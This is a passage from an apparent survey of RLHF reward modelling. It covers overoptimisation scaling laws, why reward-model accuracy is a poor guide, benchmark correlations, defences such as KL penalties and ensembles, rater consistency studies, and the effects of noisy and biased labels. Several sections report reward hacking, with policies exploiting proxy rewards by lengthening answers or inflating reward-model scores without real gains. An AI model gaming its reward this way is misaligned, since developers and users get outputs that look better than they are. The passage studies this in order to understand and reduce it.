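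Under these direct methods, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts this finding with the weak effect of policy size in Gao and colleagues' work. The two results are compatible because DPO uses the policy's own probabilities as the reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain from $M$ comparisons at a KL divergence of at most $K$ cannot exceed

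$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning starts from a fact about random draws: the best of $n$ values from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, the data cannot help anyone do better than pick the best relevant one among those. The KL limit has a similar effect, because a divergence of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the relevant data, moving further from the reference model brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. The returns to data are also small. If $pM$ goes from a thousand to a million, the ceiling rises by only about 40%.

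To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, and about 95% when they added random noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, a curve in $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy or collect human labels.

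The benefit of a larger reward model shows up in full training runs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths stayed much more stable, and the policy did better on a chatbot benchmark and about 3% better on competition mathematics.

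### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. Their goal is a better policy, and researchers call the gap between these two aims objective mismatch. Accuracy weighs every pair equally, while training favors the answers that score highest. A reward model could rank 95% of pairs correctly and still give its top scores to a few kinds of bad answer, which training would then make common. The held-out pairs also tend to come from other models, so they may differ greatly from the policy's answers.

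Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, add a further reason. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and reinforcement learning also depends on by how much. Return to the user who is panicking about a presentation, and suppose the policy gives the warm answer with probability $p$ and the blunt one otherwise. The push towards the warm answer at each training step is proportional to

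$$p(1-p)\,\big(r_{\text{warm}}-r_{\text{blunt}}\big)$$

At $p=0.5$, scores of 1 and 0 give a push of 0.25. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 rank the answers the same way but give a push of 0.005, fifty times weaker.

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

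They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost everything wrongly. This can happen when the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, with large gaps only between answers that never come up, while the inaccurate model scores a single good answer far above the rest. Because the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to produce, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

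In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model as the ground truth and trained five reward models on its labels. The five differed in how many prompts came with pairs of answers written by the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and how many came with answers from other models, taken from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by moving the ground-truth model's scores closer together without changing their order.

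| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model had perfect accuracy but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the ground truth. With longer training its advantage faded, and the true reward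 could start to fall.

The negative correlation partly reflects the design, since one of only six reward models was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues point out that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship. A second experiment, with four public reward models, is a useful check. The best reward model depended on the policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance, and training against it raised its own score the most, but without a matching rise in the true reward. High variance makes training fast, but accuracy is still necessary for training to increase the true reward. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

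### Benchmarks for reward models

Public leaderboards, such as the widely used RewardBench 2 (2025), still rank reward models mainly by accuracy. According to *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), the reward model scores four answers to a prompt and gets credit if the best answer gets the highest score, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

Several papers from 2026 compare reward models' benchmark scores with their results in use, and the relationship is mostly weak. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on the HelpSteer3 dataset correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained on them, and the correlations for RewardBench 2 were also low. A score that also checked the written reasons had a correlation of 0.95. However, all the models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, and differences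 that small would be unlikely to predict anything.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models fit individual users. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for two older datasets adapted for the same purpose. Correlations were higher in *PRMB* (2026), a study of counselling dialogue, at 0.63 for RewardBench 2 and 0.70 for the benchmark the paper introduces. That test used best-of-n sampling, which depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, and judged answers by their similarity to a counsellor's reply.

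The one clear success was on a small scale. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) compares two reward models for training an agent that searches for evidence. The reward model with the higher benchmark accuracy raised the share of good results from 19% to 40%, about ten percentage points more than the other did.

Each of these four papers proposes a new measure and finds that it works well, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the results fit Razin and colleagues' argument. A benchmark can help a developer discard a bad reward model, particularly if the benchmark's prompts resemble the intended use. But a lead of two or three points on a general leaderboard is weak evidence that one reward model will train a better policy than another.

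### What reward models get wrong

A reward model should at least distinguish answers that fit the question from answers that don't. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* with pairs of similar questions that need different answers. For example, the primary colours are cyan, magenta and yellow in a subtractive colour model but red, green and blue in an additive one. They called the test Contrast Instructions and built it from datasets for question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing.

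When given one question and two answers, reward models with 7 billion parameters scored the right answer higher 53.6% of the time. When given one answer and two questions, they scored the right question higher 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, were right about 82% of the time on both tasks.

The 49.4% is weaker evidence of a problem than the 53.6%, because it compares scores across two prompts, and preference pairs don't determine how those scores should compare. The 53.6% compares two answers to the same prompt. A likely cause of that low figure is that raters usually compare two answers that are both on topic, so the reward model is rarely trained to spot an answer to a slightly different question. Shen and colleagues tried replacing words in the training answers with synonyms and averaging each score with those of similar training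 examples. Using both methods raised the two figures to 57.3% and 54.1%. They also report that more consistent reward models produced more useful chatbots. The reward models date from 2023, and larger recent ones may do better.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked instead at where a reward model departs from the labels in its own training data. They took a public 435-million-parameter reward model and the 160,800 preference pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and compared it with an earlier version that had not trained on those pairs. Agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%. In the remaining 26%, the model scored the rejected answer higher, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. In 18% of all pairs both versions disagreed with the rater, and in 8% the earlier version had agreed and the later one did not. (The paper's abstract can be read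 as limiting the 26% to pairs on which an AI labeller disagreed with the rater, but the breakdown covers the whole dataset.)

Labels from GPT-4 Turbo, the AI labeller, suggest that some of these failures come from the human ratings rather than the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model did, but on only 34% of those where neither did. These rates must leave out ties, because GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of the dataset. When two answers are nearly equal, a small error can reverse their order, and the rater's choice may be close to arbitrary. However, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could share a bias, so their agreement does not prove the rater wrong.

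Another test does point to a fault in the reward model. Revel and colleagues had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters dropped from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect.

### Defences and their limits

The KL penalty is the standard protection, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked much like stopping early. The policy didn't move as far, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that other training settings might change this. KL divergence also measures only the size of a change, so harmless rewording can produce a large divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour considerably. Developers also can't use the penalty to find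 where the gold score peaks. The reward model's score keeps rising past that point, so finding it takes a separate evaluation or new human judgements.

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust an answer only if all of them score it highly, for instance by using the lowest of their scores. This helps when the models make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced overoptimisation. According to the title of one of these, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Razin and colleagues suggest that using several reward models also lowers the risk that all the policy's answers get nearly the same score.

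Refitting the reward model to fresh comparisons directly addresses the shift in the policy's answers. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If the constants stay the same in each round and the distances add up, splitting a run of length $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. With $b=0.5$ and $d=2.72$, as at the earlier peak, two rounds add 0.94 to the gain of 1.36, and it takes four rounds to add another 0.94. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from retraining. The estimate leaves $a$ unchanged, so the losses from random error remain. New labels also cannot remove a mistake that raters keep making, because each new reward model will learn it again.

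## How consistent are human raters with one another and with themselves?

A reward model learns from raters' choices, but raters often choose differently from one another, and a rater who sees the same answer twice may judge it differently the second time. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same judgement on the same item. Test–retest consistency is how often one rater repeats an earlier judgement. Researchers report inter-rater agreement fairly often but rarely report test–retest consistency, because few datasets have the same rater judge an answer twice.

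### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Some of it is luck. Two people who tossed coins to choose between two answers would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually do. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both raters pick the first answer half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, and raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of $(0.73-0.5)/0.5$, or 0.46.

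To turn agreement into an error rate, suppose one answer in every pair is truly better, and each rater picks it with probability $q$, independently of the other. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $q \approx 0.84$. Raters who agree 73% of the time would each be right about 84% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model that corresponds to a score gap of 1.65. With a gap of 1, as in the earlier example of the warm and blunt answers, each rater picks the warm answer 73% of the time and two raters agree on only 61% of pairs.

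Other situations would produce the same 73% agreement:

- **Clear pairs and toss-ups.** Raters always agree on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest. Half of their guesses match, which adds 27%.
- **Two camps.** On every pair, 84% of raters prefer the warm answer and 16% the blunt one, and nobody ever wavers. Two raters drawn at random agree 73% of the time, and neither camp is making a mistake.

Asking raters to judge the same pairs again would help distinguish these explanations. Members of the two camps would repeat every choice, whereas raters who guess on toss-ups, or err at random on every pair, would repeat a choice only 73% of the time.

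Kappa can mislead when nearly every item gets the same label. Two people checked test items for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when an assistant should use what it remembers of a user's preferences. On one check, one person accepted all 200 pairs of items and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa is zero. This is not evidence of careless checking, because a single rejection is too little to show whether the two would have spotted the same faults.

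For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between two ratings, so a four-step disagreement on a five-point scale counts sixteen times as much as a one-step disagreement.

### Published agreement rates

Two public datasets have several people's judgements on each pair of chatbot answers. MultiPref covers about 10,000 pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 covers about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual judgements, which the original versions had merged into one label per pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowdworkers on MultiPref and made a similar comparison using human votes from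 MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark.

| Dataset | Task | Raters compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Pick the better answer and say by how much; ties allowed | All four raters | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| MultiPref | Same | The two experts | Raw agreement | 49.9% |
| MultiPref | Same | Experts and crowdworkers, where each group was unanimous | Raw agreement | 76.4% |
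| MT-Bench | Vote between two answers | The benchmark's authors and recruited experts, where each group was unanimous | Raw agreement | 69.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Score each answer from 1 to 5 | Three to five raters | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.389 |

These rows can't be ranked against one another. The two experts' 49.9% agreement covers every comparison and counts a tie as a separate label, so it doesn't show that they agreed only as often as chance. The 76.4% covers only the 2,885 comparisons (28% of the total) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. Even on these easier cases, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, which Jha treats as a minimum. Neither the 49.9% nor the 76.4% is comparable with a weighted kappa or with the 0.46 in the worked example.

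The two weighted kappas are more alike as measures, but they come from different tasks, prompts and raters. Zhang and colleagues also counted the pairs on which raters preferred different answers, leaving out those where everyone's preference was slight or a tie. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Strong disagreements, in which each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better, were more common in HelpSteer2 (15%) than in MultiPref (11%). HelpSteer2's original public release contained less disagreement than these figures show, because its builders removed the pairs with the most.

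MultiPref was built on the assumption that raters within each group do not vary, but two experts gave different labels about half the time. The six models in the dataset ranked in the same order whichever group rated them, because individual disagreements largely cancelled out. But Jha estimates that with ten models in the same range, switching from one group to the other would change the rank of at least one model 86% of the time.

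### Raters who contradict themselves

Agreement between raters does not show whether each rater has a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine judgements. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers that seemed random, which suggested that many had no opinion. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate, though the two are the same.

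Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in two datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. They scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (2026), American raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100 without seeing any model's answers.

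Ghafouri and colleagues used an embedding model, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

Neither figure cleanly measures how often raters contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, and a rater may have good reason to score two different answers differently. Other PRISM figures in the paper are also hard to reconcile with 19.9%. The average difference across all pairs is 23.7 points, and the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold found 43,933 similar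 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them were inconsistent. That larger pool may include different answers to the same opening prompt, since participants scored up to four such answers at a time.

The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and for four of them Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expected different scores. For example, two prompts ask for a description of children abusing a cat, and one of them wants more graphic detail. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, which the paper's appendix counts as consistent behaviour. (The main text defines the categories differently, but only the appendix's definition fits the average scores.)

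### The same answer, scored again

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. There were 44, with scores between 15 and 90 points apart. They read each exchange, asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it, and sorted the cases into four categories:

| Category | What happened | Example | Cases |
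|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to give a score | An ordinary reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgement on the spot, and different considerations stand out each time | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | An answer that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
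| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the subject but has not settled on a view | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the percentages cannot show how common any category is among ratings in general. They acknowledge this limitation, and also that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently and cannot tell a non-attitude from a very unstable constructed preference by the scores alone.

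They support the categories by pointing out that the type of content predicts them. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk were non-attitudes, while none of the 18 involving opinions, values or set tasks were. However, they sorted the cases partly by type of content, so part of this pattern follows from how they sorted them. The pattern also limits how much the 57% matters for training, because inconsistent scores matter less for a greeting than for medical advice.

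Some of these cases may not be retests. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model, and a model can easily produce the same words twice in reply to a simple thank-you. A participant who scored identical replies 100 and 50 may have had both on the screen at once. Even when the replies appeared at different times, they were probably close together, because the task took 70 minutes on average, whereas Converse's respondents had months between interviews. A change of mind is therefore a less likely explanation here, and inattention a more likely one.

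### The same request in different words

Framing consistency is how often a rater gives the same judgement when only the wording changes. Three of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs test this, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that both prompts in each pair made the same request. Of 281 pairs of scores, 70.8% differed by 15 points or less, 12.5% by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% by more than 30 points.

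Raters' consistency varied with the subject. Only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The share was 22% for two prompts about reverse-engineering software and 24% for two about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0.

Raters may have noticed differences that the researchers discounted. One of the software prompts specifies finding weaknesses "without exploiting them". For a pair of prompts about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated wish to avoid harm as a reason for a lower score, and a rater could apply the same reasoning here. The two software prompts had nearly equal average scores, 48 and 49, so some raters scored the first higher and others the second. The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, which suggests that one wording alarmed people more. A rater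 with no knowledge of reactors might not realise that the two requests are equivalent.

For the four pairs that did differ in substance, raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. One person gave 100 to the milder prompt about the cat and 6 to the more graphic one, which is hard to explain as a reasonable difference of opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues classify such reversals as non-attitudes but concede that the rater might have confused the ends of the scale.

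They also ran a small survey in which 15 people scored two pairs of reworded prompts. The effect was statistically significant for only one of the two pairs, so the survey adds little evidence.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

The study's most cited figure is likely to be its estimate of what happens when a developer removes the less consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed a ratio for each rater $a$ and theme $t$:

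$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of as many of } a\text{'s scores drawn at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives more similar scores to prompts on one theme than to prompts in general, which the researchers take as a sign of a stable view. When they split the raters at the median ratio, the more consistent half gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

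They then simulated a small labelling project by drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50 for harm. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they count 17 reversals when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did, but they don't show how they got 18.6% from those counts.

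This ratio does not measure self-contradiction directly, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gave 5 to a question about the history of poisons and 95 to a request for a poison recipe would get a high ratio for telling them apart, while one who judged by topic alone would look very consistent.

A maximum score can also make strict raters look more consistent. Suppose a lenient rater gives five violent prompts 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five mild ones 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict rater scores every prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100, so the violent prompts get 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The variance on the violent theme is 250 for the lenient rater and 20 for the strict one, and its ratio to the variance of all the rater's scores is 0.20 for the lenient rater and 0.03 for the strict one, although the strict rater is no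 more certain. On the mild theme, the strict rater's ratio is higher than the lenient rater's, at 0.33 compared with 0.20, so the overall effect depends on how many themes have scores close to the maximum.

The link between consistency and strictness may therefore come partly from how the researchers measured consistency. Filtering on this ratio could remove lenient or discerning raters along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

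Such raters would also be hard to screen for in advance, because age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The ratio differed more between themes than between people, which is evidence against blaming a few bad raters, although themes would also differ if some contained a wider mix of prompts than others.

### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues do not propose abandoning RLHF, and they accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They respond to several objections:

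- **A better statistical model could absorb the noise.** Such a model could, for instance, give each rater a separate error rate. They reply that the categories need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude, but a constructed preference still contains some information. They add that the inconsistency they found leans towards lower harm scores, so it is not symmetrical noise. That second point depends on the ratio and inherits its problems.
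- **Errors average out over many labels.** Random errors do, but errors that depend on wording or presentation may not, because every rater sees the same wording.
- **Raters were simply not paying attention.** They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and score clear cases consistently, and that wording and content predict them. The reply gives no separate figures for the attentive raters.
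- **Retesting costs too much.** They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.
- **Human preferences will matter less.** Developers increasingly train on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as test suites. The reply is that people's judgements still guide safety training, personalisation and evaluation.
- **The problem may be rare or harmless in practice.** They agree that its prevalence and its effect on trained models are open questions.

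### Why raters disagree

Carelessness, unclear instructions, ambiguous prompts, different tastes or values, and the lack of any settled preference can all lead two raters to choose different answers. They lead to different expectations for a retest, and they call for different remedies:

| Explanation | If the same rater judges the item again | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The judgement often changes | More time, attention checks, better pay |
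| Unclear instructions | It stays the same if the rater keeps the same interpretation | Concrete criteria with examples |
| Ambiguous prompt | It may change if the rater reads the prompt differently | More context, or an answer that asks for clarification |
| Different tastes or values | It stays the same | Nothing needs correcting, but someone must decide whose preference counts |
| No settled preference | It changes, especially with new wording | An option to say "unsure" |

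Retesting raters cannot reveal unclear instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could be consistent on a retest while judging responses by a different standard from the others. To detect this, researchers need to interview raters or run statistical checks for items that groups interpret differently.

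Zhang and colleagues looked for causes in the answers themselves. Three of the researchers each read 50 pairs from MultiPref and 50 from HelpSteer2 on which raters had diverged, and marked every cause that seemed to apply from a list of ten. The most common were:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is longer or more detailed | 38% | 44% |
| Different layout, such as headings or lists | 20% | 32% |
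| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one ambiguous case, the user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described such a server, and the other imitated its command prompt. Overall, Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and few from rater error. They judge that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

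Their evidence is suggestive but indirect, because they inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters. They also labelled only pairs on which raters disagreed. Many pairs on which raters agree must also have one longer answer, so the 38% doesn't show how much length contributes to disagreement. The three researchers agreed moderately with one another on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

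Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref is evidence against the idea that raters disagree mainly because the two answers are about equally good. If that were the main cause, the two groups should agree more when a strong model faces a weak one. But the experts' majority label differed from the crowdworkers' on 48% of comparisons between closely matched models and on 51% of those between the most unequal models. The test is rough, because a strong model can still give a poor answer to a particular prompt.

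A better test of whether disagreement contains information is whether it can be predicted. If it were all carelessness, knowing who the rater is would help predict the next score only by revealing how careless they are. In *PluriHarms*, predictions tailored to individual raters were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus. Some of that gain could come from raters who give higher or lower scores throughout, even if they agree with others about which prompts are worse.

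Results for chatbot answers are less encouraging. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later to talk to several models without knowing which was which. A model fine-tuned to each person's earlier scores did only marginally better than one trained on everybody's scores together. This may be because people's tastes are largely shared, because they changed in two years, or because each person gave too few scores to learn from. Participants' judgements did show some stability, though. When GPT-4o simulated each participant, it predicted their individual judgements much less consistently than they agreed with themselves.

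Zhang and colleagues argue most clearly that disagreement is signal, as do Chua and colleagues, who ran the Malaysian study. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is sometimes true but think it assumes too much. They want evidence that a rater would express the same preference again before a developer builds a model that respects it. The two positions are compatible, because people with firm convictions can disagree over a question about religion, and people with no convictions about a reply to "Hello" score it arbitrarily. To find out how much of a dataset's disagreement is of each kind, researchers need several raters for each item and also need the same rater to rate items more than once. PRISM cannot provide both, because it never has two people rate the same conversation.

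### Scores and comparisons

Ghafouri and colleagues studied scores, whereas most reward models learn from choices between two answers. The rates they report therefore can't be converted into a share of wrong preference labels. Suppose a rater scores the warm answer 80 and the blunt one 40, and a week later, in a worse mood, gives them 60 and 20. Both scores have fallen by 20 points, but the rater still prefers the warm answer. If the original scores had been 72 and 70, a change of three points in one of them could have reversed the choice.

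Direct comparisons tend to contain fewer errors than orders derived from scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports this pattern across various tasks, each given to 100 people who were randomly assigned to either score items or compare them. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports the same pattern, with error rates of 17% to 42% in the converted scores, depending on the task. A tie between two scores counted as half an error, which puts scoring at some disadvantage. The researchers' explanation is that people do not compare two things by silently scoring each and subtracting.

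The two methods can even give opposite results. In experiments from 1971 that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, people chose one option over another and then put a higher number on the option they had rejected. Careful judges are more consistent. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that when reviewers at a machine-learning conference ranked papers they had already scored, the median scores matched the rankings in about 90% of cases. These reviewers were specialists judging papers they had studied, so a crowdworker comparing chatbot answers may well be less consistent.

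Kirk and colleagues chose a slider for PRISM partly because scores record how strongly someone prefers an answer. They acknowledge that the slider also adds noise to each person's ratings.

Picking a single winner can also exaggerate the difference between answers. When Chua and colleagues kept only the most accepted answer to each of their 107 prompts, the answer in position A won 57 times, B 36 times and C 14 times. Yet a majority of raters accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. Part of A's lead probably comes from how the researchers broke ties, because B received slightly more acceptances than A overall.

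## What do inconsistent and biased labels do to the trained model?

Random labeling mistakes make the difference between two answers look smaller than it is, and a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. Consistent biases, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer, can make the reward model score the worse answer higher. Collecting more labels with the same bias then strengthens the wrong ranking.

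### Random errors

Suppose a share $p$ of careful raters would prefer the warm answer to the blunt one, but each label has a chance $e$ of coming out reversed. A label in favour of the warm answer is then either a correct record of someone who preferred it or a reversed record of someone who didn't:

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $e = 0.25$, a true preference of 90% shows up as 70%. The warm answer still wins. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

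$$p_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

so the majority stays on the same side as long as fewer than half the labels flip. At $e = 0.5$ the labels are coin tosses. The ranking of several answers by Borda count survives too, if raters compare every pair equally often, because the errors change every answer's total of wins by the same formula.

The price is more labels. The margin over an even split shrinks by the factor $1-2e$, and the sampling error of a vote shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so the number needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$. That is 4 times as many at 25% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. Take a close pair, where 60% of raters prefer the better answer. About 65 labels give a 95% chance that the majority gets it right. With 25% noise the 60% becomes 55%, and it takes about 270 labels. (For a lopsided pair the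 factor is a little higher, but the numbers are small. At 90% true preference, three labels are enough without noise and 15 with it.)

Collecting more labels recovers the order of the answers but not the size of the score gap between them. In the Bradley–Terry model, noise that makes a 90% preference look like 70% shrinks the gap from 2.20 to 0.85. With the same noise, a pair on which everyone agrees would look like a 75% preference, a gap of 1.10, so the clearest differences shrink most. The smaller gap also moves the policy less. With $\beta = 1$ and an even split between the two answers at the start, the policy ends up giving the warm answer 70% of the time instead of 90%. A smaller $\beta$ would correct this for one pair but not for all of them at once.

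Real errors are unlikely to be this uniform. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that the chance of a reversed label depends on what the rater is judging, for example because long answers take more effort to read. The majority preference on a given pair stays the same if that pair's error rate is below half. The ranking of several answers may still change, because errors reduce the margin more for some pairs than for others.

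### Errors that lean one way

Now suppose 40% of raters always choose the longer answer, and the other 60% pick the better one 75% of the time. When the longer answer is the worse one, its share of the votes is

$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.25 = 0.55$$

and it wins. The chance that a majority vote picks the better answer shows how differently the two kinds of error respond to more data:

| Labels on the pair | Random errors (90% observed as 70%) | Bias towards length (better answer gets 45%) |
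|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 11 | 92% | 37% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The two kinds of error also compound, because inconsistency that would be harmless by itself lets a smaller group of biased raters decide the outcome. If a share $s$ of raters follow the length rule and the rest are right with probability $q$, the longer, worse answer wins whenever $s$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2q)$. That threshold is 44% when $q$ is 90%, a third when $q$ is 75%, and 17% when $q$ is 60%.

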